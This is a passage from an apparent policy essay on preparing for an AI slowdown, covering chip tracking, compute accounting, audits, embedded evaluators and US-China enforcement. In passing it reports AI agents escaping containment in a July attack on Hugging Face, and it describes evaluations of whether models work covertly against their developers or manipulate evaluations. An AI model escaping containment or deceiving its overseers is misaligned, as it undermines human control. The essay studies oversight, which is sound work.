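Preparing for a slowdown is cheap by comparison. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, or $840 million over ten years. If slowing down at the right moment would bring a net benefit of $1 trillion, the ten-year budget would pay for itself if it raised the chance of doing so by about 0.08 percentage points, or 1 in 1,200. Some of the other recommendations would cost far more, but several would be useful even without a slowdown. Better cybersecurity, for example, also protects against human hackers.

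In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that premature rules could obstruct progress, while slow action could leave people exposed to high risks. He warned that mature risk management could take decades. In the meantime, he favoured early if-then commitments, in which companies promise to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain capability, and revise those promises as they learn more. Companies can make these commitments before the science is settled, but they can also weaken them when a competitor gets ahead.

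thezvi supports preparing for a slowdown but admits that doing so gives some group of people the means to steer AI development, and that there are reasons to worry about that. A government could use those means too early or to protect favoured companies. Clear legal limits on who may order a slowdown, and for how long, would reduce that danger.

Preparation could also come too late if governments still have to agree on everything else after a threshold is crossed. Many legislatures need longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's botnet forecast to pass a major law. A law adopted in advance could name the measurement that triggers a slowdown, authorise an agency to order it, and end it on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

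## Verification: how compliance could be checked

A law that slows AI development once a measurement crosses a threshold depends on honest measurement. Under a treaty, the result also has to convince governments that distrust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford Martin School study, warns that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can tell if others are complying. How hard compliance is to check varies greatly with what the rule limits, because some activities leave traces outside a company and others happen entirely on its own machines.

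### What each rule requires someone to observe

To check a compute cap, inspectors need to know how many operations every large training run used, including undeclared runs. They can start from physical evidence, since a large run needs thousands of chips, a building and a lot of electricity. To check a waiting period, they need to know when a company finished training a model, who has used it since, and for what. To check a containment rule, they need to know about daily practice, such as whether a sandbox has a route to the internet and whether staff stop a run when an alert requires it.

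| Rule | What inspectors have to establish | Traces outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | The size of every large training run | Chips, buildings, electricity use |
| Waiting period | When training ended, and every use of the new model since | Almost none |
| Capability-threshold stop | Test results for the strongest model the company has | Few before release |
| Containment rule | Network settings, monitoring and responses to alerts | Escapes that reach other people's systems |
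| Research restrictions | What researchers and their AI agents are working on | Publications, hiring, large experiments |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the verification of rules on large-scale computing into several checks. Inspectors have to check that companies describe their declared work truthfully, that this work follows the rules, and that nobody does undeclared work, either on known machines or in hidden data centres. Anyone who wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a determined government would build a hidden data centre and have a 30% chance of getting caught.

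### Tracing chips from the factory

States can start checking each other's compliance at the chip factories, because there are few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip's identifier and follow the chip through packaging, sale and installation.

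*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a system in which states would have to declare the location, specifications and identifier of each advanced AI chip, as well as the machines that make the chips. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, and storage or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time. Inspectors could then visit a random sample of addresses and check whether the chips registered at each one are there.

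Chips already sold are harder to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A single hidden project could own at most that many, and probably fewer, since the missing chips presumably belong to many people. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

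Satellites can find some of the sites that records miss. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing distinctive on the outside. When Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images, it found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better.

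Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices and shops. The world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check individually. But millions of ordinary businesses use around 100 kW, as much as a hundred H100s. Inspectors also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding a data centre would hardly allow. Koopmanschap and Barten think that active concealment could hide even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding the largest of these would be difficult.

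### How many chips a training run needs

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and a large run typically uses perhaps 40% of that. In 90 days, at 86,400 seconds a day, one chip therefore performs about

10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 of these chips 90 days, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 chips the same time. The earlier estimate for 16 chips assumed lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which limit training compute.

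| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | Approximate power | Proposals that would ban larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | Two |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | None |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | One |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | The MIRI draft treaty |

A satellite would probably detect the sites in the top two rows but not those in the bottom two. A cheat could also use fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, about the smallest number that satellites reliably find, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes around 290 days. A container with 100 chips would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which 32 chips can do in 90 days. Nobody could enforce limits that low by looking for buildings, so the draft relies on tracking chips and would require even small groups of them to be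 in monitored facilities.

Detecting violations by satellite gets harder as algorithms improve. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 32,000 chips today will take about 10,700 in a year, 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. A cap meant to prevent that capability would have to fall just as fast, and within little more than a year it would cover sites too small for satellites to find reliably. If the capability takes 10^27 FLOP today, the cap would reach that point in a little over three years. Newer chips shorten these periods by fitting more computing power into the same building.

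Baker and colleagues accept that states probably can't permanently stop others from reaching a fixed level of capability. They see verification as a way to monitor the frontier while people prepare defences. This is a more realistic aim than a permanent ban, but it assumes that defences are possible and that somebody uses the time to build them.

Research is even harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading open-weight models took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a rogue group trying to push the frontier would eventually need many more chips. Scher also expects that criminalising the research would by itself cut research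 effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it would apply least to secret government projects.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

After locating the chips, inspectors still have to find out what the chips compute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the method that much of the later work builds on. It has three parts:

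1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to prove how the run produced those weights.
3. Inspectors monitor chip sales, so that nobody can gather a large number of untracked chips and train on those.

If an inspector retrieves a snapshot that matches none of the declared runs, a violation is likely. Shavit designed the system so that developers could keep their models and data confidential, and it would not affect consumer devices.

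Inspectors could make some simpler checks by visiting data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would have them read chip identifiers, examine activity logs and review the records of large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would also have them count the chips and compare the site's electricity use with what those chips should need, since a gap could reveal extra machines. The stricter MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and it would require operators to switch off any hardware whose use the inspectors could not verify.

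*Compute accounting* applies the same idea to computation instead of machines. Inspectors estimate the total computation a data centre performed and subtract what the operator declared. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate could be off by 10%, the operator could hide 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 31 times the MIRI limit of 10^24. To detect a single illegal run of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to measure the total to within about 0.3%. A low threshold is therefore hard to police even in a known data centre, unless inspectors can see what each chip is doing.

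Recording devices could narrow that margin. Network taps copy a sample of the data moving between chips, while other sensors measure power, heat or electromagnetic signals. Engineers could add these devices to existing data centres. But the most thorough taps would need redesigned networking hardware, and researchers have not fully worked out how to infer what a chip is doing from external sensor readings. Precise results might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Each side would also have to be confident that the other had not built spying equipment into the devices.

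Features built into the chip would reveal the most. A chip could sign a record of the code and data used to produce a model, or block unapproved work. Versions of the necessary security features already exist, but researchers have repeatedly broken them in leading companies' products. Fixing a design flaw may mean replacing the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of training and hardware enforcement do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance.

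Inspectors could also re-run parts of a declared training run. The developer would hand over the model as it stood at a few randomly chosen points, with the data and code that followed, and the inspectors would check whether they got nearly the same result on computers that both sides trust. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors re-run *n* of them, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

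1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of the segments in a developer's record of a training run are false, re-running 60 chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 1% are false, the chance is 45%. For a run of 10,000 segments, re-running 60 takes only 0.6% of the original compute. The check can't reveal a second, undeclared run, so it has to be combined with compute accounting. A developer might also invent records that reproduce correctly, and tests to detect such forgeries are unfinished.

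### Whistle-blowers and interviews

Large projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. The real chances may be much lower, because a government would choose loyal staff for a secret project and watch them closely.

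Rewards can encourage whistle-blowing. Scher points to the US securities regulator, which gives whistle-blowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to whistle-blowers and their families. Interviews are another established method. They can expose a violation even if nobody chooses to report it, because colleagues who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other.

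As AI agents take over research, fewer people will know what a company is doing. This weakens verification that relies on what people inside the company know, which is one of the few methods governments could introduce quickly. But inspectors could read everything an AI agent writes, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything a person writes.

### Which methods are ready

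The assessments below combine the findings of these studies with some judgement about how much work remains.

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | Feasible now, but needs an international register | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images | In use | Sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and well-hidden larger ones |
| Visits to data centres | Feasible now, if states agree | What the chips are computing |
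| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Could begin quickly | Small, loyal teams |
| Re-running parts of training | Needs trusted computers and better tests for forged records | Undeclared runs |
| Network taps and sensors | Probably years of design, testing and production | A small share of the computation |
| Features built into chips | Limited versions exist, but secure ones probably need new generations of chips | Undiscovered security flaws |

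Baker and colleagues group the main verification methods into six layers: chip features, network taps, other sensors, whistle-blowers, interviews and national intelligence work. In principle, each layer could verify an agreement alone, and if one failed, another could still detect a violation. For example, a state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers, and one of them might talk. But until the technical layers are ready, a treaty would have to rely mostly on whistle-blowers, interviews and intelligence work, and nobody can estimate well how effective these would be.

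Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known chips, because inspectors who can't verify a data centre's work can always demand that the operator cut the power. They admit they have not examined how the United States and China would check each other's inspections. That omission matters because a government that wanted to cheat would control the officials who reported on its own companies.

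### Audits and incident reports

The main difficulty with checks inside a company is getting it to show outsiders what it is doing, rather than finding hidden buildings. An audit compares a company's records and practices with a standard, usually at intervals. Amodei wants independent auditors to review developers' risk assessments. thezvi supports this but asks who would choose the auditors and decide whether an assessment is good enough. He thinks any of the leading companies could satisfy the wording of such a rule without taking it seriously, and says Anthropic has written one safety framework for a California law and another for its own use.

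Reading documents is also a poor way to check containment. An auditor who read OpenAI's safety case for its September training run might have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have had to attack the network to discover that the assumption about internet access was false, and trigger an alert to discover that the automatic stop was faulty. A useful audit of containment would therefore include unannounced drills, such as a harmless simulated escape, and record how long staff took to stop it.

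Incident reports give regulators a different kind of evidence. Fist and colleagues describe two bills in the US Congress that would cover models used only inside a company. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can greatly speed up AI research.

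Incident reports cost little to produce, and other companies can learn from them. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover its part in the Hugging Face breach. Incident reports are even less useful for checking whether a company has observed a waiting period, because if it quietly uses a model too early, nothing breaks and no outsider complains.

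### What access embedded evaluators have had

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace AI. Under his plan, they would check that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic was the first developer to give an outside evaluator employee-level access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment.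 Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Excluding architecture matters for a compute cap because training compute can be calculated from a model's architecture and the amount of data it was trained on. METR could instead calculate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, as above, if Anthropic shows it those records.

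Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level answer narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions.

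OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each assessor receives whatever OpenAI considers necessary for its evaluation, which can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with researchers. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such attempts.

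OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction on publishing employees' statements protects what they say in confidence, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

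thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but complains that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning his pledge. The complaint seems justified. An employee who notices something odd can ask another team about it, whereas Apollo receives selected material for an agreed set of questions. That may be enough to test a particular claim about a model's behaviour. It is much less suitable for checking a waiting period, because an evaluator looking for forbidden use has to search in places the company did not suggest.

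Some critics also think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He was commenting on an announcement without inside knowledge, but he is probably right about a full audit, since six people could not read every training record, alert and risk assessment that a large AI company produces. They might manage a narrower job, such as checking who used one new model during a 14-day wait.

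### Who selects and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and already has a joint business group with it under a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

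Karpf doubts that independent funding would solve the problem. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers, have the same skills and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. If the companies paid evaluators as much as engineers, the evaluators would depend on the people they were assessing. He also rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. Supervisors have power because the state requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave.

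Governments could remove some of these conflicts by charging every developer a fee and assigning the evaluators themselves. Developers would then no longer choose or directly pay their evaluators, though the prospect of a better-paid job would remain a conflict. According to Reuters, before the October announcement Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A public authority could set the same publication rules for everyone, so that evaluators would not have to negotiate them with the companies they were about to assess.

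### Inside access between rival states

National inspectors are enough to verify a containment rule, because a country that checks its own developers reduces escapes from its own data centres whatever other countries do. A failure may also leave evidence with an outsider, as the July attack did in Hugging Face's logs, so inspectors don't depend entirely on the company's own records. They would still need to visit, because a developer with bad practices can go a long time without a failure.

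A waiting period before a company uses a new model for its own AI research would be hard to verify from outside. If the company released the model to customers and also let its research agents use it on the same chips, satellite images would look the same and electricity use would barely change. Even a device that identified which model was running would not show whether an agent was improving a shopping app or designing the next model's training. An exemption for safety research makes this harder, since the same researcher may use the same model for both permitted and forbidden work. Inspectors would need logs of internal use, the research code and conversations with staff. A company could make inspection easier by keeping the new model on a separate system that starts only with an evaluator's approval.

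An international agreement on waiting periods would require both sides to grant this kind of access. China would want it at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the United States would want it at DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. But an inspector who sees enough to judge the purpose of an experiment may also learn how to repeat it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in its summary of the study by Harack and colleagues, describes the ideal as proof that each side is following the rules while both sides' most important secrets stay secure. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, an American nonprofit it chose itself, so it is unlikely to show more to inspectors acting for the Chinese government.

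AI could do some of the inspection. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to search a company's data and flag possible violations for review. Scher describes a similar system for research code, which might report that a program breaks the rules without revealing how the program works. Both sides would have to trust the reviewing model, and a developer could try to deceive it or withhold the forbidden code from it.

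*Confidential computing* protects secrets better. The two sides agree on a test program in advance, special hardware runs it on encrypted data, and only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The tools are promising for questions with a definite answer, such as a model's score on a test. But a "pass" or "fail" result won't settle many disputes over matters of judgement, such as whether a researcher used a model for safety work or for building its successor.

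Rival states could verify a high compute cap sooner than a waiting period, although the cap is a cruder limit. They could begin by exchanging chip registers and admitting inspectors to the largest data centres, which would reveal much less about how each side builds its models than the inspections needed to verify a waiting period. The waiting period could start as national law, with each government appointing evaluators to check compliance at home. Until both sides accepted deeper inspections, each would have to rely on spies, defectors and the other government's word to learn what happened inside the other's companies.

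## Enforcement: what happens to those who do not comply

A rule won't deter violations unless violators face consequences when inspectors catch them. Within a country, a regulator can fine a company and a court can order it to stop. Nobody has that authority over the United States or China, so an agreement between them has to leave whichever side breaks it worse off.

### When compliance pays

Suppose two states would rather slow down together than race, but each fears that the other will race in secret and overtake it. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one state.

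| | The other state slows down | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state slows down | 6 | 0 |
| This state races | 10 | 2 |

Both states prefer slowing down together, which is worth 6 to each, to racing together, which is worth 2. But each does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the other slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and without enforcement both states race.

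Inspections change the result because a cheater may get caught. An undetected cheater gains 4 compared with complying (10 − 6). If the other state catches it and starts racing too, the cheater falls from 6 to 2. Sanctions that cost it another 2 would leave it with nothing, a loss of 6. Let *g* be the gain from undetected cheating, *s* the loss from getting caught and *d* the chance of detection. On average, cheating is then worth

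(1 − *d*) × *g* − *d* × *s*

more than complying. Compliance pays when this is below zero, which means that

*d* > *g* / (*g* + *s*)

With *g* = 4 and *s* = 6, the chance of detection must exceed 40%. If the only penalty is the end of the agreement, *s* is 4 and the chance must exceed 50%. A government with a 30% chance of getting caught, as in the earlier example of a hidden data centre, would cheat in both cases. *s* would have to exceed about 9.3 to deter it.

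A cheater may also keep some of what it gained. For example, a state that has trained a forbidden model still has the model after it is caught. If it keeps the whole gain of 4, it loses only 2 overall when caught, and the chance of detection must exceed 67% to deter it. False accusations also raise the required chance of detection, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest state had a 10% chance of suffering the full penalty by mistake, the requirement would rise from 40% to 46%.

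Nobody can measure *g* and *s* for a real government. Each government's beliefs about them are what matter, including its beliefs about whether the other side will carry out its threats.

### What the American lead does to the temptation

A short lead makes cheating more attractive to the country behind, because it can overtake the leader before anyone finds out. Suppose an agreement halves the pace of development and China secretly continues at full speed. With the six-to-seven-month lead that ChinaTalk estimates, China would catch up in about 13 months. If Chinese companies could no longer learn from American models, the lead would be about twice as long and catching up would take about 27 months.

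The extra time helps inspectors. If they have a 4% chance of discovering the secret project each month, they have a 41% chance of finding it within 13 months and a 67% chance within 27. Deterrence requires a 40% chance of discovery, so the same inspections would barely deter cheating with today's lead but would comfortably deter it with the longer one.

The United States could cheat as well, and a long lead makes that harder to deter, because a country that expects to win a race has less to lose if the agreement collapses. If a joint race were worth 5 to the United States instead of 2, it would lose only 3 by getting caught, sanctions included, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 40% to 57%.

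Beliefs about who leads in AI already influence the talks. The Straits Times reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump has more room to approve them because he is confident America is ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. If both are right, China still has a strong reason to keep racing even though the United States is comfortable enough to talk.

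### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

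China and the US resumed AI talks in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reported on a Chinese commerce ministry briefing. 华尔街见闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which carries a Chinese state television report of the same briefing, names Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the leads. Because the same officials negotiate tariffs, they could offer trade concessions in return for restraint on AI, but a trade dispute could also stop the AI talks.

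The summit later that month produced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where China's State Council writes "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, also uses "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respects the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt it. The difference is harmless in a promise to talk but could matter a great deal in a binding limit, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while the Sanders-Casar bill uses the term for the systems it would ban.

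Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The experts VOA interviewed had different triggers in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the July agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have.

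Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The US government can't warn China about an escape if OpenAI hasn't reported it, so the channel depends on a targeted domestic measure.

### The November round

Trump has repeatedly rejected a slowdown. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also said "we have to watch it".

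Xi's public position is more favourable to international rules. At his meeting with Trump on 19 November, he called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). In July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired the summit's preparatory meetings, spoke of safe deployment and responsible application (CNA, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*).

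None of these Chinese statements includes an offer to slow Chinese developers. Coordination on safety could mean a slowdown, or it could mean exchanging test methods while both countries develop AI as fast as they can. Beijing also wants something in return. After new American chip restrictions three days before the meeting, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to deal with the problems it has created.

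The clearest result of the meeting was an agreement, reported by Bessent, between the two presidents that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This appears broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA found it in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

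Bessent had expected the November talks to cover best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the US-China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have published a result.

McGuire had said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship could support. The November outcome was consistent with that view. Trump and Xi were on unusually friendly terms and had met three times in a year, yet they announced no limits on AI development and no penalties. Other experts would consider smaller steps a success. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Melanie Sisson of Brookings thinks a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. They may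 be right, but joining the incident channel doesn't yet show whether either government would accept a real constraint, because neither gives anything up by doing so.

### A pact designed for distrust

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries could still agree to restrain AI development. She is a Harvard fellow and former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. She writes that the two governments won't agree soon on privacy, censorship or military AI, but that neither gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, escape oversight or help to cause a biological catastrophe.

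Wagman would therefore negotiate when development should slow rather than how fast it should go. The parties would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, or an unusual increase in computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified development work would slow or pause before anyone reached it. Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is the rational choice, as in the condition derived above.

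Her approach requires less political agreement than a permanent speed limit. It also does little harm if the danger never materialises, because nothing slows until the warning signs appear. But some of the signs, such as AI's share of a company's research, are as hard to check from outside as a waiting period. The threshold would be contentious too, because a strict negotiator could argue from the fast growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research that one of the signs has already appeared.

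FATF has no court and cannot fine a country, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then treat transactions with those countries as riskier, which gives their governments a strong reason to improve. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country, despite requests from Ukraine. The method works best on countries that need access to foreign banks and have few allies among FATF's members.

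### Chips, trade and the threat to leave

A state that caught its rival breaking a pacing agreement could cut off chips, restrict other trade, or stop cooperating and resume the race.

*Chip export controls* affect AI development directly, but the United States already uses them. On 16 November it tightened them to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The threat of a restriction can't deter China if the restriction already applies to it. Washington would have to relax the controls while China complied and threaten to restore them if it cheated.

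That would turn the controls into a real penalty, but it would also give China more computing power and shorten the American lead. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they will no longer be the most advanced. Selling them then would help China less, but threatening to stop the sales would also put less pressure on it. The leverage may also be shrinking. TechRadar reports that Bessent told CNBC China has ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it can legally buy, because it is trying to build its own. But he thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, a threat to withhold chips better than the H200 would stay useful for some time.

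Both sides can use *trade measures*. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Many saw the ban as retaliation for American chip restrictions. China has suspended it until 27 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The wider trade truce ends on 10 January, and Washington has announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, a dispute unrelated to AI.

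These measures also hurt the country that imposes them, so a rival may doubt that it will go through with them. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that bringing back Chinese controls on rare earths would end the truce. A government might overlook a minor AI violation to keep a truce in place. If both sides have already used trade measures against each other over steel or soybeans, they have fewer left to use over AI.

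*Withdrawal of cooperation* destroys the agreement, but it needs no preparation and is the most believable threat, because a state that discovers cheating will want to race anyway.

### Three treaties that had to deal with violations

| Treaty | How the violation came to light | What it cost the violator | What happened to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | An anthrax leak in 1979, then defectors | Very little | It survived, still without inspections |
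| INF Treaty (in force 1988) | American intelligence | Minor export sanctions, then American withdrawal | It ended in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol (in force 1989) | Countries' own reports, later air measurements | Export restrictions in one case, public exposure in another | It survived, and the violations stopped |

The *Biological Weapons Convention* has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. The first senior scientist to expose the programme did not defect until 1989, which suggests that a large secret AI project may not produce a whistle-blower quickly.

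The Biological Weapons Convention lets members complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could not credibly threaten to withdraw, because it had already given up its own biological weapons and did not want them back. With AI, a threat to resume the race is credible because either side would be glad to have more capable models.

The *INF Treaty* banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites for 13 years. But in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, which Russia denied. The United States restricted exports to two Russian companies in 2017, without visible effect, and left the treaty in 2019. Both countries could then legally build the missiles the treaty had banned.

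The United States left the INF Treaty at least five years after accusing Russia of violating it, a delay several times as long as the American lead in AI. American officials also disliked that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. A two-country AI pact would have the same weakness if a third country got close to the frontier.

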